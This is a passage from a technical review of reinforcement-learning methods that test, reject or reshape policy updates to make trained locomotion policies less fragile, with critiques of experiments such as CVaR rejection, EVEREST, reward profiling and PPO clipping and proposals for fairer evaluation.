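One reason could be measurement error in the starting LTPs. Suppose several policies each have a true LTP of 0.1%, and each enters the experiment only if a sample of 1,000 updates contains at least one failure. The policies that enter will have an average measured LTP of about 0.16%. A second sample will average about 0.1%, so the LTP will appear to fall by more than a third even if the policies haven't changed.

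The other reason is that the policy itself changes. If it is unusually fragile for its stage of training, many updates will produce a more typical policy, even without a filter.

Both effects apply equally to the runs with and without the test, because the two sets start from the same policies. Comparing the sets therefore removes these effects, which is the strongest part of the experiment's design. In a before-and-after study, improvement that ordinary training also produced would have looked like an effect of the test.

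Individual arrows are less reliable than the averages. If a policy has a true LTP of 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 updates contains three failures on average, but one to six is common. Estimates of 0.6% before and 0.1% after would give a score of 0.78 in base 10 even if the policy had not changed. Averaging over 200 runs removes most of this noise.

Runs with the test can also understate the final LTP, because candidates are more likely to pass when their estimates are too favourable. This would happen if Rahn and colleagues reused the last accepted candidate's samples for the final measurement. For a policy like A, with 1,000 samples and a 5% tolerance, the bias would be about three failures out of fifty, or under 0.03 on a base-10 log scale. That is far too small to explain an effect of the size the axes suggest, though fresh samples would remove the doubt.

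### Steps, computation and duration

If the forty steps include rejected proposals, the filtered policies changed fewer times than the ordinary ones, which would make the result more impressive. If all forty steps are accepted updates, both sets of policies changed the same number of times. Either way, the number of steps is unlikely to explain the advantage of the filtered runs.

The difference in computation is more serious. With 1,000 samples per estimate and two estimates per decision, forty decisions take 80,000 rollouts, while the ordinary runs used none for testing. A fair comparison would allow the baseline the same number of test rollouts. An obvious baseline would measure ten saved policies from a single training run and keep the steadiest one with an acceptable return. At 1,000 rollouts per policy, this takes 10,000 rollouts and no further training.

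The same-run pairs from the interpolation experiments show that some runs contain such a steadier policy, but Rahn and colleagues picked the pairs by hand, so it isn't clear how many runs do. If most do, anyone who only wants a steady final policy could choose among saved policies instead of using the rejection test.

Forty steps are also less than a hundredth of a percent of the roughly half a million policy updates in a full TD3 run. The experiment shows that a filter can move a policy to a steadier one nearby, but not whether the policy stays steady once ordinary training resumes or whether a filtered run would end with a better policy.

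The choice of α may make the result look slightly better than it would on new tasks. If Rahn and colleagues compared several values of α on the same policies and then reported the best one, part of its advantage could be due to luck.

### Rejection in full PPO runs

Jabs and colleagues provide the only other direct test. They trained PPO on the same four tasks for 60 million steps, with ten random seeds per task, and included a version with the rejection test. They then measured the standard deviation of the post-update return and averaged it over the seeds:

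| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with rejection | Change | Critic–return correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 105.5 | 89.1 | −16% | 0.49 |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 207.1 | −12% | 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 799.4 | 643.3 | −20% | 0.20 |
| Halfcheetah | 264.6 | 369.7 | +40% | 0.74 |

The spread narrowed on three tasks and widened on the fourth, for a geometric mean reduction of only about 4%. If rejection had no effect, at least three of the four tasks would still improve by chance 31% of the time.

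Jabs and colleagues report no uncertainty for these figures, and it could be large. If the figure for a single seed typically differed from the average by half of that average, which is modest compared with the differences in the 2023 paper's hand-picked pairs, then with ten seeds per method the difference on walker2d would have a standard error of about 162, more than the observed 156. The increase on halfcheetah would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the reductions on ant and hopper would each be less than one. None of the four changes would then be clear evidence of an effect.

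The last column shows how closely the critic's predictions for plain PPO correlated with the actual returns over 10,000 sampled minibatches. Across all four tasks, the weaker this correlation was, the more rejection narrowed the spread. This may be a real pattern, but a perfect match in this direction would happen by chance one time in 24, and the evidence is weaker because no one predicted it beforehand. Jabs and colleagues argue that plain PPO is already steady where the critic tracks returns well. This could explain why rejection had little to improve on halfcheetah, but not why it would make the spread 40% wider.

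On halfcheetah, every alternative that Jabs and colleagues tried had a wider spread than plain PPO, including those that penalise skewness and kurtosis. Plain PPO may have had a lucky set of seeds there.

A 20% reduction in standard deviation could mean that the failure rate of a policy like A fell from 5% to 3.2%, or only that a policy's ordinary returns became more uniform.

The standard deviation can rise even when the policy improves. Suppose A's usual return rises from 3,000 to 4,500 and its failure rate falls from 5% to 4%, while a failure still returns 500. The standard deviation rises by 44%, from 545 to 784, although the policy is better and its 10% CVaR rises from 1,750 to 2,900. The result on halfcheetah could therefore count for or against the method, depending on how the return changed.

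Jabs and colleagues chart the final returns over the ten seeds but do not give the numbers. They say returns are at similar levels for their own penalty methods, but do not say this about the rejection test. Without numbers for each method, readers cannot calculate the spread relative to the return, or check whether the narrower spread from rejection on three tasks came with slower walking.

The two experiments differ in algorithm, length and measure, so the modest later result neither confirms the earlier one nor counts as a failure to replicate it.

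### What robustness has meant so far

In both papers, a robust policy is one that keeps its return after one more update from its own training algorithm. Anyone who plans further training needs this property. A robot that has finished training faces other disturbances, such as worn joints, a heavier load, a slippery floor or noisy sensors. Neither paper includes tests of policies from the rejection method under such conditions or on hardware.

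A small change in a policy's weights changes its actions, so a gait that survives many such changes may also survive small errors in the motors. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with a modified PPO that searches for policies whose neighbours in parameter space also do well. They compared it with ordinary PPO on halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, using five training runs per method and 100 evaluation episodes each time.

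The robustness tests added random noise to the trained policies' actions, scaled the torso's mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and varied ground friction from 0.4 to 1.6 times normal. On walker2d, a 20% heavier torso cut ordinary PPO's return from 4,957 to 782, while the modified version's return rose from 5,205 to 5,284. Action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduced the return from 4,883 to 607 for ordinary PPO and from 5,129 to 2,033 for the modified version.

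The modified policies also had flatter surroundings. Lee and Yoon found that the curvature in the steepest direction was about 27 times smaller on walker2d and 55 times smaller on halfcheetah. On the hopper it was only 1.6 times smaller, yet with a heavier torso the modified policy's return hardly changed, while that of ordinary PPO fell by half. Flatness may therefore explain only part of the robustness.

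The paper's theory gives less support than the title suggests for linking tolerance of parameter changes to tolerance of action errors. It assumes that the return stays exactly constant for all parameter changes up to some size E. A change of that size moves the policy's actions by at most about ‖J‖·E, where J describes how the actions depend on the parameters. The theorem uses this figure as an upper limit on the action errors that the policy tolerates, but a guarantee would need a lower limit. Motor errors can also follow patterns that no small parameter change would produce, so tolerating small parameter changes doesn't ensure that a policy tolerates motor errors.

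The connection is even weaker for post-update CVaR rejection, which examines only the directions in which the training algorithm would move and allows failures as long as the average of the worst tenth of returns is high enough. Lee and Yoon make it plausible that steadier policies handle changed physics better, but checking whether filtering helps would require running their tests on policies before and after filtering. This would take little compute because the tests need no further training. The tests would also need to include observation noise, which Lee and Yoon did not add.

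### A better evaluation

A sound experiment would start each method from the same saved policies, including the full training state, and compare four procedures:

1. Ordinary training.
2. Training with the CVaR test.
3. Training with random rejections at the same rate as the CVaR test.
4. Choosing the best of several saved or newly trained policies, with as many rollouts as the CVaR test uses.

Comparing the test with random rejection shows whether it matters which updates the test rejects. If a random rejection restores the complete training state and doesn't depend on the candidate, the remaining updates are ordinary updates from different minibatches. A run with forty proposals and eight random acceptances should therefore behave like an ordinary run of eight steps. If it doesn't, the restoration is probably incomplete, for instance because the optimizer has kept its averages from rejected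 updates. The random rejection rate should match the test's rate separately for each starting policy, since an overall average would give fragile policies too few rejections and steady ones too many.

The fourth procedure makes the comparison fair in terms of computation. A practitioner could also use it instead of rejecting updates, by training as usual, measuring several policies and keeping one. The chosen policy then needs to be evaluated on a fresh sample of returns, because it may have been chosen for a lucky estimate.

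The paper should report LTP and mean post-update return together as its main results, for each task and each starting policy. A reasonable rule, fixed in advance, would count a run as a success if LTP falls by at least half and mean return falls by no more than 5%. The paper should also report the final policy's return, since that is the policy someone would use, and the CVaR, since the test controls it.

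Such a rule needs larger samples than the 2023 survey used. If the LTP falls from 1% to 0.5%, two samples of 1,000 updates contain about ten and five failures, and the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error. With 10,000 updates per sample, the difference is about four times its standard error. These larger samples are necessary only at the start and end of a run, so they add 20,000 rollouts to the 80,000 needed for forty decisions.

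The LTP threshold is also worth checking, because results can depend heavily on where it is set. Nisioti and colleagues compared how large a parameter change policies from different algorithms tolerate. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a policy's weights to improve it, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how the researchers defined a lost task. Reporting the LTP at 80% of the usual return as well as at 50% would catch many late falls that the 50% threshold misses.

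Nisioti and colleagues measured only policies that had solved the task, which excluded 3% of the genetic algorithm's policies but 27% of PPO's. In a test of rejection, leaving out runs that end with a negative return or an LTP of zero could likewise remove more runs from one method than another. It would be better to keep every run and report these cases separately.

The five runs from one starting policy shouldn't count as five independent policies when computing the intervals. Averaging those runs first and then resampling the starting policies gives a more realistic idea of how the method would do on a new starting policy.

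Finally, the experiment should last long enough to affect training. Testing every update in a full run would take too much compute, but filtering only the last 10,000 updates is feasible. At the roughly seven seconds per decision estimated earlier for a consumer graphics card, this would take about 19 hours per run, or around 800 hours for ten runs on each of the four tasks. The researchers could then turn the filter off, train normally for another 10,000 updates and measure the LTP at intervals. If the LTP climbed back within a few hundred updates, the filter would be useful only just before deployment.

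## Testing average return instead of tail risk

The CVaR test needs so many rollouts because it samples what the next update might do. A simpler test looks only at the candidate itself. It runs the current policy θ and the candidate θ′ for E episodes each, averages the returns and accepts the update if

Ĵ(θ′) ≥ Ĵ(θ)

where Ĵ is the average return. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state, a decision takes two rollouts, compared with 2,000 for the CVaR test at N = 1,000. If starting states or events are random, E has to be larger, but an average is still much easier to estimate than a tail.

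### Early versions

Undoing policy changes that don't increase reward is an old idea. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that saves the old values whenever it changes its policy. From time to time, the success-story algorithm computes the reward per time step since each saved change. The learner keeps a change only if this rate is higher than the rate since the previous surviving change. Otherwise it restores the older policy.

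Suppose a learner earns 100 points in its first 100 steps and changes its policy. It earns 150 points in the next 100 steps, changes its policy again, and earns 120 in the next 100. It has averaged 1.2 points per step since the second change and 1.35 since the first, so it undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 1.35 is above its lifetime average of 1.23.

This method needs no separate test episodes, and it evaluates each change by everything that followed, including the effects of later changes. If a change made the policy fragile and later updates led to falls, the method could therefore undo that change, even though it doesn't measure fragility. But the falls have to happen first, and the method evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience, so luck can strongly affect the result.

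Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, added a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and a failure probability δ. (In this section δ always means a failure probability, not the tolerance of the CVaR test.) The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for a candidate and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if

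L(candidate) ≥ ρ₋

where L is a lower bound that the true expected return meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The split matters because a candidate that looks good partly by luck would otherwise face a test on the same lucky data.

The algorithm evaluates the candidate without running it, using importance sampling, which reweights old episodes by how much more or less likely the candidate is to take the recorded actions. These probability ratios multiply across steps, so if the candidate is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. In the paper's simplest task, a small grid, episodes lasted at most ten steps. For a walking robot in a fast simulator, running the candidate is much more practical.

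The amount of data needed depends on the bound. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strictest bound needed 900 episodes to allow an improvement, or 400 when the search used cross-validation. An incremental version found improvements with as few as 50 episodes, but it used a bootstrap bound, whose guarantee is only approximate.

A guarantee for one decision also doesn't cover a whole run. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. The 2015 experiments kept ρ₋ at the starting policy's estimated performance, so small losses could not add up from round to round.

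*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) later combined the rule with PPO in simulated traffic. Their version accepts a candidate policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. At 90% confidence, the final return was 44.7% higher than plain PPO's when a truck suddenly cut in, and 108.2% higher when the car ahead braked hard. They also tested 70% and 80%, and found that higher confidence levels led to fewer policy changes but steadier progress.

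When this method rejects a candidate policy, the car keeps driving with the old one, but training continues from the rejected weights. A later candidate can therefore pass even if training produced worse policies along the way. Post-update CVaR rejection doesn't allow this, because it restores the old weights after every failed test.

### EVEREST: a test before replacing the target

*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to TD3 with a method called EVEREST. EVEREST holds TD3's target copy of the policy fixed, rather than letting it change slowly, and replaces it with the policy in training only when a statistical test favours the policy in training.

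Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, give the details in an earlier version of the work. Every 10,000 training steps on the hopper, or every 50,000 on walker2d, ant and halfcheetah, they ran both policies for ten episodes and computed Welch's t-statistic:

t = (μ̂_new − μ̂_old) / √(σ̂²_new/n_new + σ̂²_old/n_old)

Here μ̂ is the average return, σ̂ the standard deviation between episodes and n the number of episodes. A large t means that the new policy's lead is large compared with the noise. The p-value is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the new policy should replace the target if p < δ. (The paper prints the condition as p > 1 − δ. This must be a mistake, because it would select policies that look much worse than the target.)

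Tessler and colleagues report good results with δ between 0.1 and 0.2. If both policies' returns have a standard deviation of 500, the denominator is about 224. To be accepted, the new policy must then lead by about 287 points at δ = 0.1, or 188 at δ = 0.2. The simple rule at the start of this section would accept it with a lead of one point.

If a hopper stays up for the full 1,000 steps in each of the twenty test episodes, the evaluation takes 20,000 steps, twice as many as the training between tests. These steps counted towards each run's total of one million, so the comparison with plain TD3 was fair in this respect.

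They compared four methods, with five random seeds each:

- **Plain TD3** moves the target a little at every update.
- **Max without re-evaluation** keeps the policy with the highest average so far and never measures it again.
- **Max with re-evaluation** measures the stored policy again before each comparison, which removes the advantage of an old lucky score.
- **EVEREST** also measures both policies each time, but requires the t-test to favour the new one.

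Khanna and colleagues compared stability by removing the overall trend from each learning curve and averaging the worst quarter of the changes between evaluations, following Chan and colleagues. They do not use this measure, the CVaR of drawdowns (drops in performance), to decide which policies to keep.

All three selection methods had smaller drawdowns than plain TD3. But the 2019 results give little reason to credit the t-test itself, because the version that never re-evaluated its stored policy had about the same overall drawdown score as the full method. No method was the most stable on every task. The full method had the best average performance late in training, although plain TD3 led early on.

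Part of the reduction in drawdown may also come simply from changing the policy less often. The researchers scored each run every 1,000 training steps, but the target policy could change only every 10,000 or 50,000 steps. If they scored the target policy, as their description suggests, at least nine in ten hopper scores came from the same policy as the score before. A method that never changed its policy would have no real drawdowns, so drawdown is useful only alongside the return.

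Khanna and colleagues define an algorithm as internally stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the run is worse than the one before it. Separate tests, each with an error rate of 10–20%, don't guarantee this, for the same reason that Thomas had to correct the 2015 bound.

### Three rules for keeping an update

Reward profiling, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, returns to the plain comparison of averages. It can be wrapped around any policy-gradient algorithm and comes in three versions. **Lookback** uses that comparison as it stands. **Mixup** evaluates a mixture of the two instead,

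θ_mix = λθ′ + (1 − λ)θ, with λ between 0 and 1

and keeps either the mixture or the old policy, whichever has the higher average. **Three-Points** evaluates the old policy, the new policy and the mixture, and keeps the best.

Suppose the old policy averages 1,000, the new one 900 and the mixture 1,050. Lookback keeps the old policy, while the other two rules choose the mixture. If the new policy averages 1,100 instead, Lookback and Three-Points accept it, but Mixup still chooses the mixture because the new policy is not one of its options.

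The mixture is a shorter step in the same direction, since θ_mix = θ + λ(θ′ − θ). This can help if the update points the right way but goes too far. It is less likely to help in a noisy neighbourhood, where the return can change sharply even over a fraction of a step.

Three-Points also has more chances to pick a policy just because it got lucky returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 500 and E is 5, each policy's average return has a standard error of about 224. If all three policies are equally good, the highest of three independent averages then overstates the true return by about 190 points on average.

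### How many rollouts the guarantee requires

Ahmed and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many episodes to run. If every return lies between 0 and B, then

P(|Ĵ − J| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Eε²/B²)

where J is the true expected return and ε the acceptable error. To cover T updates with a total failure probability of δ, they allow each update a share δ/T. Setting the right-hand side to at most δ/T and solving for E gives

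E ≥ B²/(2ε²) · ln(2T/δ)

For an error of a tenth of the range (ε = 0.1B), 100 updates and δ = 0.05, this is

E ≥ 50 × ln(4,000) ≈ 415

episodes for each policy. Lookback needs two such sets per decision if it evaluates the old policy again, and Three-Points needs three. Longer runs add little, since doubling T adds only about 35 episodes, but halving ε multiplies the number by four. At α = 0.1, the corresponding bound for CVaR requires roughly a hundred times as many rollouts for the same accuracy.

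The main experiments used five episodes per policy (E = 5), for which the same formula gives ε ≈ 0.91B, an error nearly as large as the whole range of possible returns. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the bound describes the worst case and that the returns they observed varied much less. That is a reasonable defence of a small E, but the evidence for this setting then comes from the experiments rather than the guarantee.

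### Does the proof prevent gradual decline?

If both estimates are within ε of the truth, an accepted policy can be at most 2ε worse than the one it replaces. Ahmed and colleagues prove this correctly for a single step. In their convergence proof, they also claim that the final policy can't be more than 2ε worse than the best one the run has kept, but whether that is true depends on an implementation detail.

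Suppose ε is 50 and the current policy's true return is 1,000. The algorithm could underestimate that return as 950, overestimate the return of a candidate from 900 to 950, and accept the candidate. If the algorithm then evaluates the accepted policy again, it could estimate its return as 850 and accept a candidate with a true return of 800. Each estimate is within the permitted error, but the true return can fall by up to 2εk after k such steps.

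Storing the estimate prevents this. The accepted candidate keeps its score of 950, so every later policy must also score at least 950, which means its true return is at least 900. However many steps follow, the return can't fall more than 2ε below that of any earlier policy. But the published pseudocode re-estimates the old policy's return in every round, so the claim about the final policy doesn't follow. Storing the estimate also means that one lucky estimate can block good candidates for a long time.

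The proof's second gap is that it derives the convergence rate from an inequality for a policy that takes every proposed step, although Lookback skips some. A test with error ε can reject real improvements of up to 2ε, and a single small gradient step usually gains much less than that. The most direct repair is to count these missed gains as losses. The error then has to shrink in proportion to 1/T, instead of 1/T^(1/4) as in the paper, and the number of rollouts per estimate has to grow roughly with T² instead of √T. The theorem may still be true under the paper's conditions, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

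### Mixed results in training

The experiments covered eight simulated tasks and three algorithms: PPO, its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which has its own limit on the size of each update, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the predecessor of TD3. Each run lasted 100,000 environment steps, with five seeds per setting. Decisions came every 10,000 steps, so a run contained only about ten, and each covered a whole block of training instead of a single update.

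The table gives the final average return and its standard deviation over seeds for some of the largest gains and losses. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over uneven ground. In CarRacing, the policy drives a car using only an image of the track.

| Task and algorithm | Without profiling | Mixup | Three-Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 576 ± 750 | 1,138 ± 186 | 931 ± 345 |
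| Hopper, DDPG | 1,190 ± 600 | 1,395 ± 728 | 1,492 ± 563 |
| CarRacing, PPO | −63 ± 14 | 27 ± 22 | 31 ± 40 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 97 ± 378 | −1,004 ± 410 | 96 ± 562 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,196 ± 465 | 647 ± 284 | 724 ± 219 |
| BipedalWalker, TRPO | 105 ± 57 | −18 ± 7 | −28 ± 16 |

Mixup nearly doubled DDPG's return on HalfCheetah, but it turned PPO's small positive return on the same task into a large negative one. On BipedalWalker, all three rules cut TRPO's return from 105 to between −18 and −35. Ahmed and colleagues call this a case of "minimal gains", which understates the loss. With five seeds, Mixup's loss with TRPO on BipedalWalker is nearly five times its standard error, while its gain with DDPG on HalfCheetah is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the evidence for the loss is stronger.

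The results depend strongly on the algorithm. Three-Points raised average return on all eight tasks for DDPG, but on only three each for PPO and TRPO. A plausible explanation is that DDPG doesn't limit its steps, so it takes more harmful ones that the test can reject. PPO and TRPO already avoid many harmful steps, so the test has less damage to prevent and may block useful changes.

Stability didn't improve consistently either. On Walker2D, the paper's measure of variability rose by between 19% and 89% for every combination of algorithm and rule. These policies had also trained for only a tenth as many steps as a TD3 run in the 2023 study, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would protect a policy that already walks well.

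Profiling added about 20% to the running time. Ahmed and colleagues state that it required no extra interaction with the environment, because training reused the test episodes. This is hard to reconcile with full-length episodes of 1,000 steps, because Three-Points runs fifteen episodes per decision, which would take 15,000 steps, more than the 10,000 in the block. The paper does describe the test episodes as short, but short episodes could miss late falls.

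### Why more rollouts slowed learning

Using more episodes makes the test more accurate, but it did not always improve learning in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. When they varied E for DDPG with Three-Points on the hopper, learning was erratic at 10–20 episodes, best at 50–100 and slow at 200. TD3 with Three-Points on a simulated humanoid followed the same pattern, reaching its highest peak with 50 episodes and hardly improving with 200.

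They explain the slow learning by saying that precise estimates make the rule too conservative. But more rollouts reduce both the number of good candidates that the test rejects by mistake and the number of bad ones that it accepts, without raising the threshold. Conservatism can explain slow learning only if most candidates really are worse than the current policy, at least at first.

A robot learning to walk may have to give up a stable way of standing still before it can move forward, and its return may fall in between. An exact test would always reject the first step of that route, but a noisy test sometimes accepts it, so the errors at E = 50 could provide useful exploration. EVEREST avoids the problem by allowing its policy to get worse between tests and still replace the target later.

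Another possibility is that the extra episodes used up part of the training budget. At E = 200, Three-Points runs 600 episodes per decision, which fit into 10,000 steps only if they average fewer than 17 steps each. The acceptance rate at each E would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

In the CVaR test, a larger N makes each decision more accurate but may not speed up learning. This matters most early in training. Near deployment, when the policy already works, there is less need to pass through worse policies to reach better ones.

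### A precise average can reject the safer policy

The main limitation of these tests is that they compare average return instead of tail risk, which more accurate return estimates can't fix. If the hypothetical policy A itself returns 3,000 on average and policy B returns 2,800, Lookback rejects the step from A to B, even though that step makes a collapse after the next update ten times less likely.

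Because returns vary randomly between episodes, Lookback sometimes accepts B by mistake. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, this happens about 26% of the time with five episodes per policy and about 0.2% of the time with 100. More accurate measurement therefore makes Lookback reject the update that makes A safer more consistently. EVEREST would be even stricter, since it requires clear evidence that B's average return is higher.

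Averaging over possible next updates doesn't solve the problem, because A's mean post-update return is also higher. Random starting positions might help a little, since a robot with a precarious gait may fall from some of them. But if A fell in 5% of its own episodes and B in 0.5%, their average returns would be 2,875 and 2,788.5, and Lookback would still rank A higher.

The average test is still useful for catching updates that break a policy immediately, which the CVaR test can miss because it doesn't measure the candidate's own return. One could require a candidate to pass the CVaR test and also to have, for example, at least 90% of the current policy's return. B would pass both tests, since its return of 2,800 is above the threshold of 2,700. In a deterministic simulator, the return test adds at most two rollouts to each decision, and if the candidate fails it, the algorithm can skip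 the compute-heavy CVaR estimate.

### Judging updates after the fact

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses average reward to correct past updates in language-model training. Its method, PIPO (policy improvement policy optimization), compares the average reward on each new batch of answers with the average over the last eight batches or so. If reward has risen, PIPO makes another update that reinforces the previous one. If reward has fallen, PIPO partly reverses the previous update. The comparison needs no extra test answers, because training generates the new batch anyway. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GRPO, a training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question, PIPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 46.1% when it applied a tenth of the full correction after a fall in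 reward. With the full correction, accuracy was 44.5%, slightly below the 44.7% achieved by reinforcing successful updates and leaving unsuccessful ones uncorrected. PIPO can also reinforce a harmful update while the model is improving. If reward has been rising by one point per batch, the average of the last eight batches is 3.5 points below the latest, so an update that lowers reward by two points still counts as an improvement.

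## Making policies less fragile without rejecting updates

The tests described so far determine whether to keep an update after the training algorithm has computed it. Other methods change how the algorithm computes the update, so that the resulting policy is less likely to be fragile. These methods need few or no test rollouts. But because they don't run the policies that a further update could produce, they can miss failures that the CVaR test would find.

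### Limiting the size of each step

TRPO and PPO both predict how good a new policy will be from episodes recorded with the old one. They use the advantage Â(s, a), an estimate of how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The predicted gain per step is

L(θ) = average of [π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] · Â(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s (a probability density, for continuous torques). Making good actions more likely raises L. But the average covers only states that the old policy visited, so the prediction is reliable only if the new policy acts almost like the old one.

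Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on how wrong it can be. If G is the predicted gain in discounted return, then

J(new) ≥ J(old) + G − C · KL_max, with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and KL_max is its largest value in any state. A_max is the largest absolute advantage. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, so a KL_max of 0.01 still allows a loss of 396 times the largest absolute advantage. This guarantee is useful only for tiny steps. TRPO therefore maximises L while keeping the average KL divergence over visited states below a limit δ. (In this section, δ is a KL limit, not the tolerance of the CVaR test.) *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case limit for this version and noted that such steps usually improve the policy.

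An average divergence can hide a large change in a few states. If the divergence is 10 in one state out of 1,000 and zero in the others, the average is 0.01. That one state could be the one where the robot has to catch its balance.

TRPO also approximates L by a straight line and the divergence by a quadratic curve, so the step it computes may exceed the divergence limit or fail to raise L. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that TRPO handles this with a backtracking line search, which tries the full step, then shorter and shorter ones in the same direction, until the divergence is within the limit and L has improved. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The line search is itself a rejection test, but it uses only data recorded before the new policy has been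 run, so a step can pass even if that policy would perform badly.

PPO replaces the limit with a simpler rule. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write r for the ratio π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and maximise the average of

min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â)

where clip moves r to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. At ε = 0.2, a good action stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than before. But other samples can push its probability further, because they all change the same weights. Clipping therefore removes an incentive for large changes without forbidding them. It also has no effect on the first gradient step from each batch, where every ratio is still 1.

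Limiting how far each update moves the policy helps. In tests on seven simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither. The negative average came mainly from a very negative score on halfcheetah.

Small policy updates can still cause falls. Suppose a policy draws each torque from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. A KL divergence of 0.01 for one torque lets its mean shift by about 0.04. The new policy can make a shift like this at every time step, and in a precarious gait the differences grow until the robot falls. By then it has reached states that are missing from the recorded data because the old policy never visited them.

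The theory also concerns policies that choose their actions at random. Their expected return averages over many slightly different episodes, so it decreases gradually as more of those episodes end badly. Rahn and colleagues measured returns without this randomness, so each policy had a single episode that either included the fall or didn't.

"Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood" reports noisy neighbourhoods around PPO policies despite the clipping, so limiting the step doesn't solve the problem. A KL limit can't be used with TD3, because its policy is deterministic and any change in a deterministic action makes the divergence infinite.

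### Penalising unusual distributions of returns

Jabs and colleagues wanted to make policies steadier without sampling the post-update distribution. They replaced PPO's critic with a distributional critic, which predicts 51 quantiles of the returns that could follow a state instead of just their average. If Z(s) is this predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are:

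kurtosis = E[(Z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The method subtracts either the kurtosis or the skewness, multiplied by a weight w, from each advantage:

Â ← Â − w · kurtosis(Z(s)) or Â ← Â − w · skewness(Z(s))

They expected this to help most where plain PPO's critic tracks the returns after an update poorly. The table shows how the standard deviation of the post-update return changed relative to plain PPO, averaged over ten seeds:

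| Task | Critic–return correlation | Distributional critic alone | With skewness penalty | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.20 | +56% | −72% | −75% |
| Ant | 0.49 | −11% | −7% | −27% |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 0% | −39% | −75% |
| Halfcheetah | 0.74 | +18% | +9% | +56% |

On the first three tasks, the kurtosis penalty narrowed the spread by more than the rejection test's 12–20%. Jabs and colleagues give no uncertainty for these figures either. If results vary between seeds as assumed earlier, the reductions on walker2d and hopper are both more than four standard errors from zero. The reduction on ant is only 1.4 standard errors from zero and the increase on halfcheetah 1.9, so those two could be chance.

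The distributional critic alone made walker2d much less steady, so the benefit there seems to come from the penalty. But the correlations don't predict the size of the benefit well: ant and hopper have almost the same correlation, yet the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other. The hypothesis is that the *variance* of the critic's predictions follows the variance of the returns across many policies. The published correlations compare individual predictions with individual returns around the final policy, so they don't quite test it.

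It isn't obvious why the method should work, because the critic learns how returns vary under one policy, not how they change after an update. Brax's physics is deterministic, so most of the variation in returns must come from random starting positions and the random actions that PPO takes during training. The two kinds of variation could plausibly be linked, since a gait that fails after a few random torque errors may also fail after a small change in the policy's weights. But random errors partly cancel over time, while a change in the weights can push the gait the same way at every stride.

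Kurtosis is also a strange measure of danger, because the penalty on it can favour frequent failures over rare ones. If policy A's returns of 3,000 and 500 came from different episodes, and 5% of episodes failed, their kurtosis would be about 18. For B, which fails a tenth as often, it would be about 198. A policy that failed half of the time would have a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

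Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish good outliers from bad ones. A policy that usually returns 500 but reaches 3,000 in 5% of episodes has the same kurtosis as A. Jabs and colleagues argue that even extremely good outliers are hard to learn from. That may be true late in training, but early on a rare good episode may be the first sign of a better gait.

The skewness formula has the opposite problem. A long tail of low returns makes the skewness negative, so subtracting it *raises* the advantage. With w = 0.1, A's skewness of −4.1 would add 0.41. The paper describes high absolute skewness as the problem, so the code may use the absolute value.

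A more basic problem with both formulas as printed is that the penalty depends on the state but not on the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount. Subtracting such a term is known to leave the expected policy gradient unchanged, and many algorithms do it just to reduce noise. The penalty could then influence PPO only indirectly, for example through clipping, which treats positive and negative advantages differently. (The paper also defines the critic for state–action pairs, and a penalty based on that version would affect the gradient directly.) One test would be to shuffle the kurtosis values randomly among the states in each batch. If the spread still narrowed, the shape of the predicted distribution couldn't be the reason.

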